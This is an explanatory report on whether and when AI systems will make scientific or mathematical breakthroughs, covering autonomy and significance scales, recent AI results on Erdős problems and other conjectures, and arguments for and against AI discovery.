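# When AI will make a scientific or technical breakthrough: alone, or through skilled human teams

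## What counts as a breakthrough, and as an AI making it?

Computer programs have helped with scientific discovery for decades, mostly as instruments, while people chose the problem, designed the procedure and interpreted the output. Since 2025, general-purpose AI systems have also begun to produce new mathematical proofs and other research results in response to questions in ordinary language. That has turned an old speculation into a forecasting question: when will an AI system first produce a scientific or technical result that experts regard as a breakthrough, and will it do so alone or through skilled people who work with it?

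People who argue about AI breakthroughs often have different events in mind. In 2024, half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the researchers behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* pointed out in October 2025 that the award honoured the science behind the system, not a discovery the system had made. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Either could be called an AI breakthrough in casual speech, but the AI system itself produced the argument only in the Erdős case.

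### Models, agents and proofs

A model is a trained AI system. In this report, it is usually a large language model, which has learned from a large body of text and can write prose, code or proofs on request. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a programming environment, and takes many steps without new instructions from a person.

Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, is a typical example. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three components, each of which calls a Gemini model. A Generator writes a candidate solution, a Verifier checks it for flaws, and a Reviser fixes small ones. If a flaw is fatal, the Generator starts again. The loop ends when the Verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. The developers separated the Verifier from the Generator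 because they had noticed that a model can recognise flaws in its finished answer that it missed while producing it.

A proof is a chain of logical steps that ends at the claim. Long proofs are hard to trust because some run to hundreds of pages and take experts months to check. Language models also tend to fill gaps with plausible text, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. A formal proof is easier to trust because its author writes it in a computer language such as Lean or Isabelle, and a program checks every step. In July 2026, an Anthropic employee announced that a model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about when one can work back from a formula's output to its input. Lean had confirmed the result before Buzzard woke up the next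 morning.

Lean can confirm only that the proof establishes the statement in the file. People have to judge whether that statement is the one mathematicians meant and whether it matters.

Quick checking also helps in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a scorer marks each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. In much of science, scoring would require a slow experiment or an expert's opinion, but a program can check a formal proof, or a sum with a known answer, in moments. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement by 16 researchers that the International Mathematical Union endorses, says AI companies find mathematics attractive because they can generate and check vast numbers of problems and never run out of feedback. It adds that the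 strategy of training on mathematics often rests on the assumption that skill at proving theorems will carry over to reasoning in general. Much of the disagreement about AI in other sciences is about whether that assumption holds.

### The steps of research

Research consists of choosing a question, finding an idea that might answer it, carrying out the idea, checking the outcome, and explaining why it matters. Published lists divide the process slightly differently. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people and agents work together in science, lists problem framing, literature review, hypothesis generation, experimentation, analysis and review. In its funding call *AI Scientist*, the British research agency ARIA asked for systems that form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it in a laboratory (ideally a fully automated one), interpret the results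 and write the report.

"The AI did it" can refer to any one of these steps or to the whole chain. Autonomy, the share of the steps that the AI system carries out without human intervention, also varies between kinds of work within a single project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an openly published model, rates AI systems on a five-level scale for building other AI systems. They reach level 4 for running experiments and deploying models, which means they plan and execute independently within objectives that people set. The ratings are lowest for the work that depends most on new ideas, designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms. That work is rated at level 2 and never above level 3.

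Completing a whole research project is also much harder than completing any one step. Scientific American reported that when Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues tested 57 agents, the agents completed specific science-related tasks about 70% of the time but whole projects, from idea to full report, only 1% of the time. Those agents date from 2025, and better ones have come out since, but the chance of failure still grows with each added step. If an agent has a 70% chance of succeeding at each of ten steps, independent of the others, it will complete all ten less than 3% of the time.

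### Important, and not only new

A result can be new without being a breakthrough, as AI work on the Erdős problems shows. The mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues these questions, which Erdős left open, on a public website, and developers now widely use them to test AI systems. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on the 700 problems then listed as open. Thirteen of its answers correctly addressed the question Erdős had intended, a hit rate (the share of attempted problems that a system solves) of just under 2%. Nine of those thirteen problems already had solutions in the literature. Of the four answers that seemed new, two resolved only one part of a longer problem, and experts the team consulted thought none of the four would make a research paper on its own.

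Aletheia solved Problem 1089, and people then found the answer in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realised they had settled an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues conclude that many of these problems had stayed open "out of obscurity rather than difficulty".

A breakthrough is a result that independent experts in the field judge to be correct, new and important. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, told Scientific American that a prizeworthy discovery must be useful, have a rich impact, and open a door to further understanding. Those criteria are one way to define "important" for the biggest breakthroughs.

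The judgement must be independent because almost everyone close to an AI result has a motive to inflate it. Companies want to sell their systems. Feng and colleagues, who work for such a company, add that mathematicians have reason to overstate the AI system's part in their own papers, since doing so brings far more publicity. Any verdict on a result from 2026 is provisional, because peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year, and for some problems only a handful of people in the world can assess a solution.

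### Direct results and team results

A result is direct if an AI system supplied the decisive idea and carried it out, while people only set the task and checked the output. It is a team result if skilled people steered, corrected or completed the AI system's work while it was under way.

The line between an AI working alone and one working through a human team is not sharp. People always build the model and train it on what other people have written. Counting that as participation would make every result a team result and the distinction useless, so only contributions made during the work count. People usually choose the problem too. This is a more serious contribution, but a doctoral student who solves a problem suggested by an adviser still gets credit for the solution, and it seems fair to treat a model the same way.

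Choosing the problem is a human contribution that is easier to miss. Feng and colleagues say that several of their papers grew out of lucky successes in a wider testing effort, and that Aletheia made no progress by itself on most of the research problems they tried. They suspect that finding the successes currently takes an intuition for what such systems can and cannot do. Someone who uses that intuition to pick the right problem out of hundreds has contributed something, even if the transcript shows only a question and an answer.

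Sometimes a conversation with a model leads a mathematician to the key idea, though the model never states it. Feng and colleagues class such cases as primarily human work, even when the research might not have happened without the AI system. They count their solutions to Erdős problems as autonomous, although people corrected minor inaccuracies.

Some results are hard to classify. *A Human–AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* (Yin, 2026) proves that two standard models of magnetism in a chain of atoms, which physicists normally treat separately, are equivalent. By Yin's account, the AI system constructed the change of variables that makes the proof work, and Yin recognised the hidden symmetry that explains it. The AI system then found that the theorem holds for arbitrary interactions between the atoms, and Yin realised that these interactions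 may also vary along the chain. The decisive construction came from the AI system, so the result would count as direct if judged only by who wrote the proof, but it is a team result because a physicist had laid out the programme and stayed involved throughout.

### The strictest standard

In 2016 the biologist Hiroaki Kitano, now chief executive of Sony AI, challenged researchers to build an AI system that could make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050. His *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021) sets two goals. The system must perform research "highly autonomously", making discoveries at scale. It must also choose its topics strategically and be able to explain the value, methods, reasoning, applications and social implications of its findings. The Alan Turing Institute's version, quoted in the University of Bath's *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries* (2024), asks for work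 comparable, and possibly superior, to that of the best human scientists. Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, takes this to mean that the system would oversee the whole process and decide which questions to answer, which experiments to run and which data to analyse.

Kitano separates automation from autonomy. Adam and Eve, two robot scientists of the 2000s and 2010s, ran experiments in a closed loop, Adam on yeast genes and Eve on drugs for neglected diseases. Kitano calls them highly automated but not autonomous, because people had designed the problem and the process in detail. A system that is given a question and works out for itself how to investigate it is only "semi-autonomous" in his terms. He doubts that any system will be completely autonomous, since its owner's intentions will always influence what it does.

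The Nobel Prize is a symbol in Kitano's challenge, and only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible for one anyway. He would regard the challenge as practically met once the Nobel committee had to worry about whether a candidate was human. He also wants a continuous flow of discoveries, not just one.

That makes the Challenge a poor test for the *first* AI breakthrough, whatever its merits as a long-term goal. A system could settle a famous century-old problem without help and still fail the test because a person had assigned it the problem, or because it never did anything comparable again.

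### A graded scheme

Feng and colleagues instead proposed a scale modeled on the standard levels for self-driving cars, with separate axes for autonomy and significance. The autonomy axis has three levels. At level H, humans produce the core mathematical content and the AI system's contributions are minor or auxiliary. At level C, both contribute something essential. At level A, the AI system generates the core content without essential human intervention, though people remain responsible for the final paper.

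The significance axis has five levels, which apply regardless of how the result was produced. Level 0 is work of negligible novelty, suitable for a student contest or a doctoral exercise. Level 1 is a new result that falls short of a professional research paper, and level 2 is work that a respectable journal would publish. Level 3, a "major advance", belongs in one of the five leading general journals of mathematics. Level 4 is for landmarks of generational importance, such as the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture. A breakthrough as defined above is roughly level 3 or higher.

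Three of the papers to which Aletheia contributed show how the autonomy levels work in practice. All three sit at level 2 for significance.

| Paper | Who chose the question | Who had the idea | Who carried it out | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time of a decision-making algorithm | People | People; Aletheia sharpened one bound | People | H2 |
| Inequalities for particles that repel one another | People | Aletheia, in an outline with the key lemmas | People, partly with simpler proofs of their own | C2 |
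| "Eigenweights", constants in arithmetic geometry | People | Aletheia | Aletheia | A2 |

In the eigenweights case, the mathematicians asked for one family of constants, then for two more, and received a fully correct solution each time. The solution drew on a branch of mathematics unfamiliar to the people who had left the question open.

Level 2 is deliberately very broad because it has to cover nearly everything that professional mathematicians publish, and Feng and colleagues warn that "A2" does not mean AI tools have caught up with those mathematicians. Levels 3 and 4, the top of the scale, were empty in February 2026, when *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) claimed no results at either level for Google DeepMind. The results that started the current argument came later.

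The meaning of "fully autonomous" depends on the scale, and other scales do not match this one. At the highest level of autonomy in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide to working with such agents, a researcher still provides the idea or question, outlines the plan and reviews the results. The top level in *ZGCM-1* requires the AI system to identify research objectives itself. Feng and colleagues give the eigenweights paper their highest autonomy grade, but it would not reach the top level in *ZGCM-1*, and Kitano would call it semi-autonomous.

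### Solving a problem and posing one

These standards differ most in who asks the question. In the Jacobian case it was again a person, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Levant Alpöge, the Anthropic employee who announced the counterexample. A problem that people have already posed comes with a target, a test of success and a reputation. People accept that disproving a conjecture from 1939 is important largely because the conjecture is so old. Whoever poses a new question has to show that the answer would be worth having.

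Buzzard thinks machines are "abysmal" at posing questions. He told Roytburg that the ones they produce are boring, obviously true or obviously false. He also observed that the great conjectures are named after the people who posed them, not the people who settled them. His view of machines is one mathematician's impression and might soon be out of date.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) raises the possibility that a system following its own sense of what is interesting might develop a separate "AI mathematics" that people already know or do not care about. This work would be fully autonomous, but it would not contain a breakthrough until human experts understood why it mattered. The paper also describes a hypothetical system, "MathZero", that receives only the foundations of mathematics and must rediscover the rest. That would be a striking demonstration of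 autonomy, but it would produce little or no new mathematics.

Kitano worries less about uninteresting output. He thinks scientists who pursue only what looks important miss discoveries whose value depends on later ones, and he wants AI systems to explore large numbers of unpromising hypotheses that no human group has the resources to test. He acknowledges that this is harder than searching through moves in a game such as Go, where exhaustive computation succeeded, because the space of hypotheses has no clear limits and testing one usually takes an experiment.

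### What mathematicians should disclose

Readers can apply these distinctions to a result only if someone says how it was produced. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026, asks mathematicians to disclose any use of automated tools, including language models, proof assistants and other mathematical software, in a section of their papers titled "Tool and computational resource disclosure". It asks reviewers to be equally open about their own use. Because models often fail to cite the earlier work behind a result, it also asks authors to actively look for that work and credit it, and to say so when they cannot trace it. The declaration objects to results that appear only in press releases and blog posts, often with no paper that others could evaluate.

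Under the declaration, only the human authors remain responsible for correctness, and automated systems should not receive credit. As a result, readers can no longer tell from the author list who had the ideas. The eigenweights paper names a single human author, although all of its mathematical content came from Aletheia.

The declaration leaves the form of the disclosure section open, so a paper could comply by naming the model without making its role clear. Feng and colleagues go further with a "human–AI interaction card", a short table that records in order what the people asked and what the system returned. For results at levels C and A, they suggest also publishing at least the prompts and outputs that contain the essential new insight.

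### Four questions to ask of any claim

- Who chose the problem? This includes whether people picked it because they expected the system to succeed, and how many other problems the system failed on.
- Who had the decisive idea, and who worked it out? A hint halfway through, or a person who isolated the core of the problem beforehand, can turn a direct result into a team result.
- Who checked it? The check may be a formal proof, an experiment or a reading by specialists, and it counts for more when it comes from outside the organisation that built the system.
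- Who explained it? Mathew said of the Jacobian counterexample that one can confirm it is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

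## Why do people expect AI breakthroughs soon, eventually or never?

### Patel's puzzle

In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why language models had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery", even though they had memorised more or less everything humanity has written down. Patel argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice, for example, two facts about a disease that nobody had put side by side and that together point to a cure. People have been trying to answer his question ever since.

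Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He said that discovery takes both knowledge and skill, and that the models had plenty of knowledge but only middling skill. He expected their skill to rise as developers scaled them up. He was most hopeful about biology, where he thought the difficulty lies more in knowing many facts than in finding the right formula. He said the models were "just on the cusp" of putting such facts together. But he admitted that he had no real answer to the harder question of why so much knowledge had not already given them an advantage.

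Eighteen months later, the question still had no accepted answer. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) repeated a quip from 2023, that the models had probably made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them", but said this was now less clearly true.

The puzzle assumes that anyone who knows the relevant facts will see what follows from them. The history of science gives some reason to doubt that, because people, too, can miss a connection for a very long time. Patel himself later gave a good example. Herders must have known the essence of natural selection for thousands of years, yet Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* only in 1859, almost two centuries after Newton's much harder theory of gravity. When the biologist Thomas Huxley read Darwin's book, he remarked how stupid it was not to have thought of that.

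### Wyeth's challenge and the replies

In February 2025 Cole Wyeth, a researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong, wrote that language models "have never done anything important". He said they had proved no theorem anyone cared about, written nothing anyone would want to read a year later, and contributed no new insight to any science. He called this a crux, meaning that a counterexample would change his mind. Abram Demski, another LessWrong writer, asked readers whether they had one.

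The people discussing this had little evidence of AI breakthroughs. Demski had heard a rumour about a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis until a model explained what was going wrong and suggested a setup that worked. The chemist searched for the idea and did not find it anywhere. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz had praised an idea for cancer therapy from OpenAI's o1-pro model, but he was an early tester and a known enthusiast, and readers wanted to know whether the idea worked. Google's AI co-scientist had given a team studying drug-resistant bacteria five hypotheses, one of which matched the team's own unpublished result, but another reader reported that the team had already published a related finding and had given it to the system.

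The examples from mathematics were firmer. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a language model wrote millions of short programs while an evolutionary search kept the best. A few of these programs constructed a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, a new record on a question mathematicians already cared about. One critic in the thread did not think this was a language model proving something, because the model was only one part of a larger search. Another reader mentioned a paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez in which models suggested a conjecture and found a clearer proof of it than the authors' own. Wyeth objected that the humans had proved it first.

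In the discussion of that paper, one reader suggested that much of what mathematicians call insight consists of producing half-baked ideas and discarding most of them. On this view, if a model produces the ideas and a person rejects most of them, the two have the insight together. People who credit only the person until the model can do the whole job will eventually see a sudden jump, even though the work had been shifting to the model gradually.

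Wyeth said a proof of any open conjecture would satisfy him, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for that purpose. The mathematical results of 2026 met that standard, but his view had already shifted before the best known of them. Early that year, after losing a bet over a new model's score on a measure of AI progress, he wrote that he now thought powerful AI was more likely than not to arrive very early.

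### The case for soon

Most people who expect breakthroughs soon base their view on how developers now train models. A model that only imitated text might never get beyond what the text contained. Reinforcement learning rewards any answer that passes a check, so a model can learn methods that no book describes. This has worked very well in programming and mathematics. These people argue that science should be next, because scientists also test their claims.

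A model trained to imitate text can learn facts that the text never states. Demski cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then say that the city was Paris and use that fact to answer other questions. Demski added that the setup was artificial because the researchers already knew the answer, and that it was still unclear whether models do the same with facts nobody knows.

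AI could also greatly increase the number of researchers. Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, points out that a country can train more scientists only up to a point, because the ablest people tend to go into research first. He cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that this effect has lowered the average ability of American researchers by 37 to 53%. Human scientists also need decades to reach the frontier of their field. A company that has trained one capable research agent can run as many copies as it has chips for, and every copy starts out already trained on the literature. In OpenAI's recent work on brain disease, thousands of agents each examined the effect of disrupting a gene in the mouse brain, an analysis that the team thought would have taken people months to a year. The work produced leads for further experiments.

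The benefit of running many copies of a model depends on how likely a single attempt is to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *N* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five thousand give 99%. But copies of the same model share its blind spots, so their attempts are not independent, and if *p* is zero, no number of copies will succeed. Someone also has to identify the success among the failures, which is easy for a formal proof but slow for a drug.

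Smith's third reason is that many past innovations came from carrying an idea from one field to another, and AI models are trained on writing from every field. Aletheia's solution to the eigenweights problem is a small example. Amodei is hopeful about biology for the same reason.

Smith goes further and expects AI to remove the "theory bottleneck", the time scientists need to explain a new experimental result, because models are so good at mathematics. This seems to be the weakest part of his case. In Patel's interview with Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, the two discuss how Hendrik Lorentz worked out the equations of special relativity before Einstein but still lacked the theory. Lorentz thought the equations described what happens to objects moving through the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light waves. Smith concedes that AI systems seem to be improving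 more slowly at open-ended conceptual work and that people may still have to supply it. He would bet against that lasting much longer, though he allows that it might.

Amodei has not changed his mind. In a second interview with Patel, about three years after the first, he said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. His claim that we are "on the cusp" is hard to test because he gave no date. A fairer test would be for companies to run far more copies of much better models on biology and chemistry for several years. If the resulting leads kept failing in the laboratory, the case for "soon" would be much weaker everywhere except in mathematics.

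### Theories that took centuries to confirm

Training on checkable rewards works only if results can be checked soon enough to use in training. Patel argues, in notes he wrote after talking to Nielsen, that the greatest scientific ideas can't be checked that soon.

In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. Athenians objected that the stars would then shift in the sky as the Earth moved. They do, but so slightly that nobody measured the shift until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838. Copernicus had revived the idea in 1543, with a model that predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. It also needed more epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers added to make the orbits fit. A training procedure that scored theories on accuracy or simplicity would have rated Copernicus's model below Ptolemy's.

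His theory did explain, without special additions, why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. It also implied that Venus should show phases like the Moon's, which Galileo saw in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, implied the same things.

Failed predictions are not much more decisive. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had calculated. Astronomers reasoned just as sensibly when they proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury also strayed, but Vulcan did not exist. Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915.

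Patel concludes that developers cannot easily build a training loop for big conceptual breakthroughs, because the reward would come decades late. Patel also concludes that a society of AI scientists would need members with different hunches who stick to them unreasonably, as some chemists did after William Prout proposed in 1815 that atomic weights are whole numbers. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5 seemed to clearly refute this, until scientists realised almost a century later that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights.

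The argument works well against the claim that reinforcement learning will master science because science is testable, but less well against AI breakthroughs in general. Physicists had accepted special relativity long before 1940, when measurements on muons, short-lived particles produced by cosmic rays, confirmed that time slows down for fast-moving objects. Einstein developed the theory without that data, using judgement he had acquired in some other way, and a model might acquire similar judgement from human writing and from problems that do have quick answers. Nielsen doubts that anyone can turn such judgement into a method, because he says science gets stuck at exactly the places where the methods that worked before no longer apply. That is a reason to want many researchers trying different things, which Smith thinks AI will provide.

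Many breakthroughs, moreover, take far less time to confirm than heliocentrism did. Astronomers confirmed Neptune within the year, and formal proofs are quicker still to check. If slow confirmation were the main obstacle, AI should be speeding up discovery more in fields where results are quick to check than in others. The closest thing to a test of this is *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software security flaws and a likely one in mathematics, but little in optimisation, where researchers look for better solutions to problems with a numerical score. That is puzzling, because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried, with a simple model and at trivial cost. One possible explanation METR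 gives is that people use different amounts of computing power to run models in each field.

Quick checking therefore helps but is not enough. *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, a sceptical 2026 essay from The Intrinsic Perspective, proposes that fields may also differ in how *searchable* they are. Even a program that can score any answer instantly might not help if good answers are too rare for a model to find one.

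### The case for eventually

People who answer "eventually" think that current systems lack something specific and that engineers will find a way to add it, but they disagree about what is missing.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern takes up Patel's puzzle in *LLM Daydreaming*. He notes that tens of millions of people had made serious use of chatbots since 2022, so there should have been at least a few accidental breakthroughs. He proposes two explanations. The first is that models lack what is usually called continual learning. Developers freeze a model once they have trained it, so it learns nothing from its own work. Gwern compares it to a person with amnesia who can form no new memories, and he knows of no such person who ever produced a major new idea. The second is that people never stop thinking, while a model does nothing until somebody sends it a prompt. People get ideas in the shower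 or in dreams about things they had not considered for years.

He sketches a remedy for the second gap, a "day-dreaming loop" that would run in the background:

1. The system picks two concepts at random from its memory.
2. A generator model looks for a connection between them that is not obvious.
3. A critic model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The system stores whatever scores well, and the stored idea can itself come up in later pairs.

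The last step keeps supplying the process with new pairs of concepts to try. A memory of a million concepts contains about 500 billion pairs, and each new idea adds another million. Nearly all of these pairs are worthless, so the loop is expensive. Using the human brain as a rough guide, Gwern guesses that background thinking could multiply the cost by up to twenty. Few customers would pay that for an occasional insight, which may be why companies do not sell such a system.

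The critic is the hard part. Suppose that one pair in a million yields a good idea, and that the critic accepts every good idea but also one in a thousand bad ones. It will then accept about a thousand bad ideas for each good one. Gwern calls the search "self-adversarial", because it will also find bad ideas that the critic mistakes for good ones. A critic that could reliably tell which ideas will prove fruitful would need the judgement that Patel thinks nobody knows how to train. The software engineer Sean Goedecke has tried to build something similar. Simply giving a model two ideas and asking for connections did not work well, though he used 2025 models such as OpenAI's o3.

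The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 is evidence against Gwern's diagnosis, at least for mathematics, because an ordinary chatbot could also find it without daydreaming. The Intrinsic Perspective recounts how the mathematician Xiao Ma got the same disproof from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a model already on sale to the public. Ma did little more than tell it that a disproof existed and ask for a few profound ideas. The essay uses this to question how much better OpenAI's unreleased model really was. Ma's result also makes the old quip about not having asked more plausible, because an important result had been within reach of a public model.

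Patel puts more weight on continual learning than on daydreaming. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. One test of his view is whether a model that cannot learn on the job can still carry a research programme through several years, with each result building on the one before. Single proofs do not show whether a model can do this.

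In a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced in July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto named long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data as likely obstacles to good autonomous research in mathematics. Models had just done very well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but contestants there spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while research takes months or years. Litt added that some of these obstacles might be overcome soon or might have been overcome already.

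Seven months later he decided that he had been too cautious. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him as expecting to lose a bet against AI mathematics, on which he had given 3 to 1 odds. He thought he had misjudged even the existing models, let alone the next ones. He still did not consider them as original as the very best mathematicians, and he asked whether a model could invent a concept such as a scheme or a perfectoid space, which reorganised large parts of modern geometry. He made these comments in February, before the year's most striking results.

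Limited access to experiments differs from the other gaps because a smarter model would not fix it. Readers of Demski's question worried that models might propose hundreds of plausible ideas in biology, most of them wrong, with no laboratory available to test them. In 2023, Amodei also named work in the physical world as an area where models might fall behind. Engineers can build automated laboratories, so this is a reason to expect breakthroughs later rather than never.

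### Not with language models

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts most openly published models, thinks the current approach to AI produces the wrong kind of mind for making breakthroughs. After Amodei predicted that AI would compress the discoveries of the 21st century into five to ten years, Wolf replied in *The Einstein AI model* in March 2025 that on current trends we would get "a country of yes-men on servers".

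Wolf starts his argument with his own career. He had always been a straight-A student, good at guessing what the examiner wanted, but when he started a PhD he found that he was a mediocre researcher. He could not invent anything that was not already in a book, and he found it very hard to doubt what he had learned. Wolf thinks developers are building the same kind of student. They measure progress with exams such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, whose questions are very hard but have definite, already known answers. He argues that scientific revolutions come from people who ask what nobody else has dared to ask, such as Copernicus, who contradicted all the "training data" of his day.

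Nielsen gives Henri Poincaré as a supporting example. Poincaré seems to have understood both principles from which Einstein derived special relativity, yet in 1909 he still thought that some force physically squeezes moving objects. Nielsen guesses that Poincaré knew too much to give up the old view, but says some historians would dispute this.

The unit distance result only partly supports Wolf. The model did not behave like a yes-man, since it refuted a belief held by Erdős, whose authority may have sent human mathematicians in the wrong direction. But it was still answering Erdős's question, which fits Wolf's view. Wolf had already said he was "quite convinced" that a model would soon find a proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, but he did not think that would amount to a paradigm shift. He said the same of move 37, the surprising move that helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat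 the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He considered it an excellent answer to a problem already defined by the rules of Go, and contrasted it with inventing the game. He made that comparison again in June 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Wolf did not need to revise his main point after 2026, but one of his supporting claims no longer holds up well. He wrote that language models had generated no new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts, and they have since come very close to doing so in their best mathematical results. Refuting the rest of his argument would require a model to pose a question that experts in the field adopt as their own, or to open up a new area of research. As a test, Wolf suggests training a model only on what people knew before a major discovery, then seeing whether it starts asking the right questions. He admits that this is difficult, because most models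 learn from nearly everything humanity knows.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models are held back by their architecture. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun argues that such a system has no proper internal model of the world for testing plans, and that its mistakes pile up. If each token has a probability *e* of putting the answer permanently off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. When *e* is one in a thousand, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000.

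The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion follows only if a model can't recover from a mistake. A model that notices a mistake can go back and fix it, as Aletheia does. Long correct proofs would be hard to explain if errors accumulated in the way LeCun describes. His other objection, that language models lack a model of the world, is harder to test with mathematics and would matter most in the experimental sciences.

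*A Bear Case*, a set of predictions posted to LessWrong in 2025, makes the broader prediction that none of the known ways of improving AI will be enough to reach AGI, a system with the full range of human abilities. The results of 2026 are weak evidence for or against this, because a system could settle a famous conjecture and still fall well short of AGI.

### Not with any machine

None of these sceptics thinks machines are inherently incapable of breakthroughs. Wolf expects no revolutions "until we find a way" to make models question what they have learned. LeCun is working on architectures he believes will do better. Wyeth's claim was about what language models had done so far.

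The claim that AI will never make a breakthrough comes mostly from an older generation. Gwern opens his essay with a remark that William Fifield attributed to Picasso in 1964, about the new calculating machines: "But they are useless. They can only give you answers." Wolf has the same complaint, but he allows that the problem could be fixed.

The physicist Roger Penrose gave the best-known argument for a limit of this kind in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable within it. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can still see that such statements are true. He concludes that their understanding does not come from following an algorithm, so no ordinary computer can have it. The standard reply is that a person can see that such a statement is true only if they know the system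 is consistent, and nobody knows this about a system complicated enough to reproduce a mathematician's reasoning.

Penrose's conclusion is about understanding. Even if he is right, a computer that lacks understanding in his sense might still produce a proof that experts judge important. One direct breakthrough would refute the claim that no machine can ever make one, but it would not refute Penrose's conclusion.

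## Have AI systems solved important mathematical problems alone?

An AI system has probably solved an important mathematical problem alone at least once. The strongest example is an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, which leading mathematicians judged important. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 settled an even better-known problem, but the public accounts do not show how much the user steered the model. Several earlier claims turned out to be mistaken or much smaller than they sounded.

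### Two false alarms

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found papers in which other people had already solved them, and the executive withdrew the claim after Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, objected. "Open" on the website means only that Bloom does not know of a solution.

Two months later Kevin Barreto and Liam Price made a similar mistake. Barreto was an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Price had left college before finishing. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, they began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another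 user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that he had made this mistake twice, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Problem 397 turned out to be a question from the test China used to select its 2012 Mathematical Olympiad team. If a model was trained on much of the internet, its training data may include a solution to such a problem, so a correct proof is weak evidence of discovery until somebody has looked for an older one.

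### Problem 728

Barreto and Price succeeded with Problem 728 in January 2026. The problem is about factorials, where *a*! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *a*. Suppose that *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × *k*!, where *k* = *a* + *b* − *n*. The question is how large *k* can be. The proof shows that *k* can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log *n*, for infinitely many *n*, even when *a* and *b* are both comparable in size to *n*.

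Sothanaphan (2026) explains the argument in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. Setting *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k* turns the question into one about the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. By Kummer's theorem, a prime *p* divides this number exactly as many times as there are carries when one adds *m* to itself in base *p*. For example, when *m* = 5, the binary sum 101 + 101 produces two carries, and the number of ways to choose 5 things from 10 is 252, which 2 divides exactly twice. The task is therefore to find an *m* that produces enough carries in every relevant base. The proof counts the values of *m* between *M* and 2*M* that fail in some base and shows that they cannot fill the range.

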